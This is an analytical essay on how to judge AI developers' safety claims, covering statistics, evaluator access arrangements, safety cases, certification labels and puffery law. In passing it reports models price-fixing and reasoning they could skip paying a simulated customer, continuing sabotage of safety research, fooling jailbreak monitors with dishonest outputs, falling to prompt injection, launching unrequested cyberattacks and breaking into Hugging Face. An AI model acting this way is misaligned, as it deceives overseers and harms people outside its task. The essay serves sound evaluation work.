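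Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, in which it initiated price-fixing with competitors, though it refused to commit insurance fraud. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If it would behave better with real customers, as it might, the test overstates the problem. So test awareness could push a safety figure in either direction, and readers usually can't tell which.

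A model can also deceive the grader. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who found that frontier models can produce dishonest responses that fool every output-only jailbreak monitor they tested. If a developer relies on such a monitor, the published rate partly measures what the monitor can detect.

### What the number of trials allows

Even a perfect test leaves sampling error. All the trial counts in the table below are hypothetical. OpenAI has published none for Astra's 3.4%.

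| Failures | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 29 trials | 3.4% | 0.6% to 17.2% |
| 17 in 500 trials | 3.4% | 2.1% to 5.4% |
| 170 in 5,000 trials | 3.4% | 2.9% to 3.9% |

All three rows give the same figure to the same decimal place, but in the first row the true rate could plausibly be five times the published one.

A result of zero is even easier to over-read. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 trials without a failure, so a perfect result over 300 trials is still just compatible with a rate of about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Anthropic reports that a new set of safeguards stopped every prompt injection attack on Mythos 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what users will meet, up to about 2.3%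 of such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Anthropic also built the safeguards in response to poor results on this test, and it doesn't say whether it held back any attacks to test them on.

Small failure rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But real failures tend to cluster. In the coding test, 0.45% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded without extra safeguards, and attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. If the attempts had been independent, about 59% of scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 8 of the 40 scenarios (20%) did, because the successes were concentrated in a few weak spots. This clustering makes the risk lower for the average user than it would be if attempts were independent, but higher for anyone whose work resembles one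 of those eight scenarios.

Developers also report many measures. Suppose a company compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 independent measures and nothing has changed. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a "statistically significant" improvement by luck, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. The chance of at least one significant decline is the same, so readers who see all 20 results have a fair chance of noticing that the changes are noise, but readers of a summary that includes only the improvements do not. Real measures overlap, which lowers the 40%, but a long system card contains far more than 20 of them.

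### The Simula analysis of Anthropic's card

Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, have examined Anthropic's June system card with this sort of problem in mind. The team, led by Michael Riegler, assessed the reporting rather than the models, and compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings.

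The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test frameworks or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't rerun anything, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They credit Anthropic with saying more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test answers during training. But they say Anthropic has stopped disclosing certain details about contamination.

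The researchers' most serious charge is that the card contains safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". According to the summary, Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, and it is worse at blocking prompt injection and handling self-harm risks. The researchers call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

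Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reassuringly describes the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The card's summary and tables support the three specific complaints to different degrees.

| Regression | In the executive summary | In the body of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to sabotage safety research | Not mentioned | 14% for Mythos 5, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
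| Prompt injection in web browsers, with the safeguards then in use | Not mentioned | 6.5% of attacks succeed, against 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| Conversations about self-harm | "Some regressions" | 54% handled appropriately by Mythos 5, against 70% for Mythos Preview |

Simula's "seven times" comes from the first row, but the critics' own summary leaves out an important test condition. AISI gave the models a record of work in which an AI agent had begun to undermine a safety project, and measured how often each model continued the sabotage. When no sabotage had already begun, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. It also refused to help with parts of safety research less often than the earlier models (7.2% of the time, against 14.6% to 18.1%). Someone who read only the summary would probably think the model sabotages research spontaneously.

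They still have a point about how Anthropic presented the result. Anthropic's list of key findings omits the rates and describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to this kind of manipulation, which understates an increase of seven to fourteen times. AISI calls the increase "noteworthy" because a model that slips into bad behaviour in real use might persist in it, though AISI also says that models may never encounter such a situation.

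Simula is right about prompt injection in browsers but too sweeping about prompt injection overall. Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the coding and computer-use tests, and it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's executive summary mentions these three results but omits the browser one. Later, Anthropic calls Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. But with the safeguards then in use, browser attacks were 13 times as likely to succeed against the underlying model as against Opus 4.8, which was also on sale. Anthropic reports this in the same chapter, along with the new safeguards it planned to deploy.

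The self-harm complaint is the weakest of the three, because Anthropic acknowledges the regression in the executive summary. Mythos 5 scored 54%, with a margin of error of 14 points, and Mythos Preview scored 70%, with a margin of 13. If these are ordinary 95% margins from separate samples, the 16-point drop has a margin of about 19 points, so chance could explain it. The drop from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 74% is stronger evidence of a decline. Anthropic's policy experts, who reviewed the conversations, also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. So there probably was a decline, but the 54% and 70% are poor evidence of its size.

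Simula also criticises a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This seems to refer to the original version of a measure against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic changed the measure two days after the card came out. In the revised version, Anthropic's apps pass such requests to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The criticism therefore looks fair for the first version but out of date for people using the apps.

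Simula's summary includes no reply from Anthropic, but before publishing the card, Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos Preview to compare the alignment section with internal discussions and look for misrepresentations or missing concerns. The model described the section as fair and reported that every substantive concern it had found appeared there with quantitative results. Anthropic thought the tone of the review was perhaps slightly too warm. A review by the company's own model is weak evidence, and this one doesn't answer Simula's main complaint, which is that the regressions weren't prominent enough, not that the card left them out.

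The researchers add that comparable regressions appear in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documents and that the problem is industry-wide. OpenAI's wording does follow a similar pattern. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with" GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that the regressions are not statistically significant for most categories of disallowed content. It likewise calls the image test results in the GPT-5.5 Instant card "on par" and says that minor regressions have "low statistical significance". These tests concern unsafe or prohibited output, which is rather different from sabotaging research, so the similarity is mainly in the reporting.

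"Not statistically significant" is also weaker reassurance than it sounds. If a model's failure rate doubled from 2% to 4% and the developer ran 300 trials on each version, the difference would fail to reach significance about 70% of the time. And "most categories" allows for a significant regression in at least one.

### Who found the faults

Defenders of exact figures can fairly reply that people discovered these problems because somebody published numbers. If Anthropic had written only "somewhat more vulnerable", nobody could have objected that the increase was at least sevenfold. The strength of this reply depends on who found each problem and what they needed to find it.

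| Case | Concerns | Who found it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Capability | ARC Prize | Its own test and access to the model |
| Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified | Capability | OpenAI | A test that outsiders could also examine |
| Three time horizons for Sol | Capability | METR | Its own method and access to the model |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Safety | AISI | Early access from Anthropic |
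| Continued sabotage by Mythos 5 | Safety | AISI | Early access, including the model's full reasoning |
| Browser attacks and self-harm conversations | Safety | Anthropic | Its own internal tests |
| Faulty prompts behind GPT-5.5's hate score | Safety | OpenAI | The prompts and the model's answers |
| Mismatch between Anthropic's summary and its tables | Safety | CAISS | The published card |

In this small and unsystematic set, outside evaluators found two of the three capability problems with their own tests and could have found the third. For safety problems, they mostly depended on the developer to give them early access or to report its own bad results. This fits Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument that the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce.

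The defenders are clearly right only about the last row. Publishing the figures let outsiders see that a summary was more favorable than its tables, but it does much less to expose a fault in the test itself. Without OpenAI's explanation, an outsider could have seen that 0.868 was a low score for hateful content but could not have found out why.

Developers also have less reason to look for errors in their favour. OpenAI investigated the hate score because it was bad, and the SWE-bench Verified audit covered problems that models often failed. Both checks were well suited to finding items that made models look worse than they were, but would be unlikely to find a grader that marks harmful answers as harmless, because that error produces a good score.

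Some bad news comes from outside the published tests. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a worse score on any alignment test.

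## The case for independent checking over wording

An adjective and a percentage on a launch page have the same weakness because the company wrote both. OpenAI chose the words "most aligned" for GPT-6 Astra, and it also chose the tasks, setup and grading behind the 3.4% figure. People who put independent checking first think readers worry too much about wording. They would ask of any claim, vague or exact, who could have contradicted it and whether that person was free to do so in public.

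A hypothetical example shows why the freedom to publish matters. Suppose an outside evaluator reviews 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, and endorses 90 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones. An endorsement then raises a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 82% (90 / 110), and a criticism lowers it to 11% (10 / 90). These percentages are the same however the developer worded its own claim.

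Now suppose each developer hires three such evaluators, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes only the favourable reviews. An unsafe model has a 49% chance of getting at least one endorsement (1 − 0.8³), and a safe model almost always gets one. An endorsement now raises the reader's confidence only to 67%. The evaluators are as skilled and honest as before, but their work is much less useful to readers because the developer chooses which reviews to publish.

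### Degrees of checking

"Independently tested" can describe very different arrangements.

| Degree of checking | What outsiders can confirm | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | The test suits the claim | The developer ran the test as described and reported all the results |
| Reproducible artefacts | The result recurs when somebody else runs the test | The test resembles real use |
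| Outside testing before release | How the model behaves on tests the developer didn't write | The released version behaves the same way |
| Outside review of internal evidence | The developer's evidence supports its conclusion | The developer handed over everything relevant |
| Embedded evaluators who may publish without approval | The company's internal practice matches its public account | Anything off limits, or that the evaluators had no time to examine |

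The first two degrees let readers check a claim themselves, at least in principle, but dangerous test materials are hard to publish. For such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review, which would give a claim strong but qualified weight. If that is also impossible, the developer could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. The proposal covers papers submitted to a conference, but a reader could apply the same scale to a system card.

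Outside testing before release lets people with different ideas attack the model, as when AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within hours. But evaluators often get limited access and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the final version is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

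Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

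Evaluators may also need protection from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or results. For example, a developer that can read an evaluator's test prompts could train its next model to handle them.

Outsiders who review internal evidence see more of the company but usually follow an argument the company has built. For a pilot review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment but cautioned that critiquing a developer's case differs from building an independent one. METR (2026) later read the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions, including their scope and the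 stated reasons for them.

These reviews are more informative because reviewers can find a developer's claim poorly supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including an internal survey of how staff used the models. Ordinary readers had only Anthropic's summaries, but METR had seen some of the underlying material through other work with the company.

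### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions. The company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

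The terms of an outside evaluation matter more than its aim. CNA reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

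The right to dispute redactions partly solves the problem of silence. A reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether it hides a trade secret or an embarrassment, but METR can say whether it thinks the redaction is justified. METR went further in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

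Anthropic grants these rights to few evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and OpenAI has made its own agreements.

| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may challenge redactions publicly |
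| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI's pilot with Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

A statement that "independent evaluators reviewed our biological risk assessment" would therefore mean less if the evaluator were in the first tier. SecureBio may do excellent work, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights. But until Anthropic expands them, readers can't treat a lack of published criticism as evidence that SecureBio had none.

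These terms came out of a dispute. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work in its report.

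According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model). Donors fund the organisation, and its *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. El Destape, in *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, reports that METR also refuses money from employees of the companies it evaluates.

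UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily access but not for authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, though doing so after a critical report would look terrible.

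In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord adds some political pressure, but it is voluntary and, as NDTV Profit reported that month, legally unenforceable. The pledge is also broad enough that a two-week test by a paid contractor and METR's arrangement could both count as partnering with an evaluator.

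OpenAI's November 16 agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire show how much the details can differ. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

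The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over evidence that only employees could supply, such as whether managers ignored a warning. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, which is an important protection. It can, however, ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to rely on Apollo's judgement.

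So with embedded evaluation, readers still can't check the result themselves, but they rely on the evaluator's word instead of the company's. For most people that is probably better, because METR has less to gain from a favourable verdict than Anthropic does and has already published an unfavourable one.

### OpenAI and AISI on the same model

OpenAI's and AISI's tests of Astra seem to give opposite results. OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes in its workplace test fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra. AISI ran both models in a simulation and counted how often they completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of the task. According to The Next Web (September 2026), Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, switched off.

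AISI's gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Two equally dangerous models would rarely differ by that much, even with so few runs.

Both results can be true because the tests cover different situations. A model can become more careful with email and purchases without becoming more careful in a hacking exercise, where attacking is part of the task and the hard part is knowing where to stop.

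Greater skill could also explain much of the increase. To complete an unrequested attack, a model has to attempt one and succeed. Suppose Sol attempted one in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those, while Astra attempted one in 36.5% and succeeded in 80%. The completed rates would be 6.3% and 29.2%, the same as AISI's, even though Astra was slightly less inclined to attack. These attempt rates are invented, and Astra may well have attempted more attacks than Sol, but in either case the harm to the simulated target depends on the attacks completed.

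A reader can reasonably conclude that Astra behaved better than Sol on OpenAI's workplace tasks and worse in AISI's simulation. These results don't justify averaging the two, or treating 29.2% as the chance that Astra will attack something during ordinary office work. Ordinary customers use the model with the classifiers on, so the AISI result matters more for people who use Astra with weaker safeguards, potentially including OpenAI's own staff and vetted security researchers.

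This is good evidence for the independent-checking view. Nobody could have learned about the simulated attacks by studying the wording of OpenAI's claim or by rerunning its workplace test. AISI, a separate organisation, got the result by asking a different question, but it still needed OpenAI to provide an unreleased model and turn off the filters.

### How much confidence a safety case can support

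Developers can use a *safety case* to defend a decision to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on narrower claims that each need their own evidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how certain anyone can be of a safety case's top claim. It distinguishes the probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A weather forecaster who has been right on 19 of every 20 days she predicted would be sunny might say she is 95% confident in her next forecast of sun. In a safety case, the equivalent figure is the probability that the argument adequately supports its conclusion.

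The researchers applied two methods to a small part of a case that a model cannot provide serious help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. The product method multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent. The "sum of doubts" method subtracts the total doubt about the components from 100%, which gives a more cautious answer. They found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each component. The other rows below apply the same arithmetic.

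| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, product method | Overall, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93% |
| 95% | 69.8% | 65% |
| 90% | 47.8% | 30% |

A developer could be 90% sure of each of an argument's seven components and still have less than an even chance that the whole argument holds. With 70 components, the developer would need to be about 99.93% sure of each to be about 95% sure of the whole. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can be that sure of components that involve judgements about the future, such as what attackers will try next.

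An argument is more likely to hold when it has backup evidence. If two independent lines of evidence each have a 90% chance of being sound, and either is enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. The researchers mention diverse supporting arguments as a possible improvement. But two arguments may rest on the same test, and a fault in that test would undermine both.

The component probabilities are often subjective, so a third party may have little reason to accept the developer's numbers, however well they are worded. Outside review helps with this problem. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning external reviewers to find what they call "defeaters", doubts that could undermine the case. They also tried estimating probabilities with AI models instead of a panel of experts, which makes the process easier to repeat. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and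 models trained on similar material may overlook the same problems.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. An evaluator can criticise a developer's safety argument, but can't yet point to an agreed level of confidence that it fails to reach.

### Labels and certificates

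Most people will never read a safety case or a METR report, but they might see a label showing that somebody has checked the system. A few studies have examined how people respond to such labels. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They found that labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially in high-stakes scenarios. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In Seal We Trust?*, found that seals generally did not change participants' trust, though they did increase it among those who trusted the issuing institution.

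A label can mislead if the check behind it is lax. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Disreputable sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. AI developers could be similarly tempted to seek an easy-to-get certificate if customers couldn't tell it from a rigorous one.

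Labels might also make people less vigilant, so even an honest certificate could do harm. Suppose an uncertified assistant makes a harmful mistake in 4% of tasks and its user catches half of them, so 2% get through. A certified assistant makes harmful mistakes in only 3% of tasks, but its user relaxes and catches a fifth of them, so 2.4% get through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a study that measures only trust can't establish whether a label makes people safer.

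All three studies concern consumer labels, which are much simpler than the reports AI evaluators publish. METR's promise to describe the limits of its work could reduce the problem for people who read the report, but it won't help someone who sees only "independently evaluated" in a headline.

### Access, time and money

Critics of the METR arrangement mostly object to its scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Employee-level access gives the team as many documents as an employee would have, and a small team that also designs its own tests will leave many of them unread. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none and suggests treating its findings as those of a pilot.

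Small teams can find serious problems quickly. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring systems, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. But finding a fault is much easier than showing that there are none, so a short review deserves more weight when it reports problems than when it is reassuring.

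Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. In METR's list of its risk assessments, the only entries marked "no company involvement" concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, METR needs permission. An evaluator that expects to need access again has some reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it takes no payment. Developers choose whom to invite, and in the pilot with four developers, they had a right to withdraw.

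Personal ties raise a similar concern. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Much of the relevant expertise is inside these companies, so a rule against hiring their former staff would exclude many of the people best able to spot a flawed test. If evaluators published these ties instead, they could keep that expertise and readers could judge the ties for themselves.

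Independent checking requires scarce staff and creates security risks, even when the developer doesn't pay for it. Placing six evaluators in each of the 12 companies with published safety frameworks would take 72 people with rare skills. Giving more outsiders access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

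Before the Anthropic arrangement, METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Some people had assumed it was an auditor, which suggests that an evaluator's name can reassure readers about more than the evaluator has checked.

### Why evaluators still need specific claims

Wording still matters in one respect, because an evaluator needs a claim that evidence could contradict, and "our most aligned model" isn't one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

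For the OpenAI pilot, Apollo is assessing four claims. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. This claim contains no number, but a single clear attempt in the company's records would disprove it. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. That claim is harder to settle because an evaluator can examine only attempts that someone has noticed or deliberately provoked.

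## Whether readers discount general praise

General praise does little harm if nobody relies on it. The argument is that readers expect a company to praise its own product, so a phrase like "our most aligned model" barely changes their opinion of the model. Courts in the United States have built a legal defence on this assumption, and the defence often protects a company before anyone has collected evidence about how readers understood the praise.

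Researchers have tested whether investors, shoppers, holidaymakers and people buying small online businesses ignore general praise, but not whether readers of AI safety claims do.

### How the puffery defence developed

In 1891, during an influenza epidemic, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Elizabeth Carlill used a smoke ball for about two months, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company replied that the offer was a "mere puff", sales talk that nobody should take literally. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1892), the English Court of Appeal relied heavily on the deposit in rejecting that defence, and made the company pay. If the company had only called its product "the finest remedy in England", Carlill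 would almost certainly have got nothing.

*Puffery on the Market* (Osovsky, 2016) traces the puffery defence in American law back to the sixteenth century, when the rule was "let the buyer beware". Buyers could examine a horse before paying for it, so the law didn't help those who failed to look. By 1887 a court was reasoning instead that everybody knows sellers exaggerate, so a buyer has no right to rely on what they say. In 1918 Judge Learned Hand wrote of "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously".

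Courts recognise two forms of puffery. One is a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as a promise of the lowest prices in the universe. The other is a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. "Our most aligned model" would probably fall under the second, although a plaintiff could argue that it implies a comparison OpenAI can measure.

When investors sue over a statement, courts ask whether a reasonable investor would have found it important. In one case Osovsky describes, a company called Centel said an auction of its business was going "very smoothly" when bidders were showing little interest. Shareholders who had bought shares because of the good news lost their suit. The court reasoned that everybody expects a seller to "look and talk on the bright side".

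### Goldman Sachs and the share price

Vagueness can also help a company by serving as evidence that a statement didn't affect its share price. The investment bank Goldman Sachs told investors for years that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest and that its clients' interests always came first. In April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, sued the bank over a mortgage investment. The commission alleged that Goldman had not told buyers that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell about 13% that day.

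Shareholders led by the Arkansas Teacher Retirement System then sued. They argued that Goldman's assurances had kept its share price from falling sooner, not that they had pushed it up. To sue as a group, the shareholders relied on a legal presumption that a company's public statements affect its share price. Goldman could defeat that presumption by showing that these statements had not affected the price.

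In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider how generic a statement was when they decide whether it affected the share price. Suppose a company says it has faith in its business model and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. The share price may well fall, but that doesn't show that the earlier statement had been holding it up. The company still has to persuade the judge that the statement had no effect on the price, so being generic doesn't automatically protect it. In 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, found too wide a gap between Goldman's broad assurances and the detailed allegations that had moved the price, and ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class.

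The same reasoning would apply to a listed AI developer that called safety its priority and lost 10% of its value after news that its agents had broken into another company. The fall would seem to show that investors cared about the break-in, not that the slogan had reassured them. Professional investors also do much of the trading that sets share prices, so even perfect evidence about the price would reveal little about how an ordinary customer reads a launch page.

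### The courts' reasons and their critics

Judges have offered two main reasons for protecting puffery besides the claim that nobody relies on it. One is that managers are entitled to be hopeful about their own business, and the other is that companies would stop discussing their prospects if every failed forecast led to a lawsuit. The legal scholar David Hoffman has pointed out that the second reason fits badly with the claim that nobody relies on puffery, because investors who ignored vague forecasts would lose nothing if companies stopped making them.

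Osovsky examined 233 federal securities decisions from 2009 to 2013 in which a judge used the word "puffery". The defence succeeded in 171 (73%). Most judges simply labelled the statement vague or optimistic and cited older cases. They often added that investors don't rely on such statements, without explaining how they knew. One judge wrote that investors are "too sophisticated to rely on vague expressions of optimism rather than specific facts".

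Evidence that general praise misleads people has sometimes made no difference in court. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a jury found the slogan likely to deceive a substantial number of consumers. The appeals court overturned the verdict in 2000, holding that "better", standing alone, was too general for anyone to justifiably rely on.

In *On Puffery*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues that the puffery doctrine is supposed to cover claims that consumers ignore, but really covers claims that courts decline to judge. Her example is C&H Sugar. In 1977 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the company not to call its sugar superior without proof. In 1995 the company persuaded the FTC to allow lines such as "C&H tastes best", because competitors were using similar praise and it could not respond.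 Tushnet reasons that if C&H needed puffery to compete, puffery must have affected what people bought. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since companies also spend money on advertising that doesn't work.

She also criticises a court that treated "1080p", a technical standard for television screens, as puffery because the buyer didn't know what it meant. The term had an exact meaning, and an engineer could easily have tested whether the television met the standard. Similarly, a customer who doesn't understand "jailbreak resistance" may still take it as a factual assurance and suffer if it is false.

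Tushnet would keep a version of the puffery defence for claims whose truth a court can't reliably determine. This gives the doctrine a sounder basis, because judges know more about what they can determine than about what consumers believe. But the defence would no longer rest on the reassuring assumption that readers ignore general praise. A court could decline to rule on "our most aligned model" without implying that readers had ignored it.

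Another critic, Jennifer O'Hare, thinks vague statements can be valuable because insiders make them. A company that describes its finances as "strong" is condensing many facts that outsiders can't see into one judgement, and investors may want that judgement more than they want more figures. OpenAI's staff likewise know far more about Astra than the system card contains, and their candid overall opinion would be worth having. But a launch page gives their employer's opinion, and readers can't tell how far it differs from the staff's.

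### Belief

The studies of vague praise measure at least three things: whether people believe the praise or think it important, whether it changes what they choose, and whether it changes what they pay attention to. Evidence on one of these can't settle the others, because a person can disbelieve a slogan and still buy the product.

Older advertising studies reviewed by Osovsky suggest that people often believe puffery. In 1978 Morris Holbrook showed people car advertisements in either factual or subjective language, and they rated the claims about equally important and believable either way. In 1980 Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll showed consumers five commercials. On average, 80.5% of them thought the commercials made the claims stated in the puffs, and 44.7% thought they made the claims the puffs only implied. Those percentages don't measure whether people believed the claims, but in a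 later study the two researchers found that people were as likely to believe puffed claims as factual ones.

People may also read more into a vague word than its author intended. Tushnet cites the FTC's research on general environmental claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly".

| What people took the claim to mean | Share |
|---|---|
| Made from recycled materials | 61% |
| Recyclable | 59% |
| Made with renewable materials | 54% |
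| Biodegradable | 53% |
| Made with renewable energy | 48% |
| Non-toxic | 45% |
| Compostable | 40% |
| No negative environmental impact | 27% |

Many of these people read specific claims into "green" that the seller had never made, rather than discounting the word. The FTC concluded that a seller could hardly ever substantiate all of those claims and advised against using such words without qualification. Readers could treat "aligned" and "safe" in the same way. One reader might take "safe" to mean that a model refuses to help with weapons, another that it keeps data private, and a third that it gets medical facts right.

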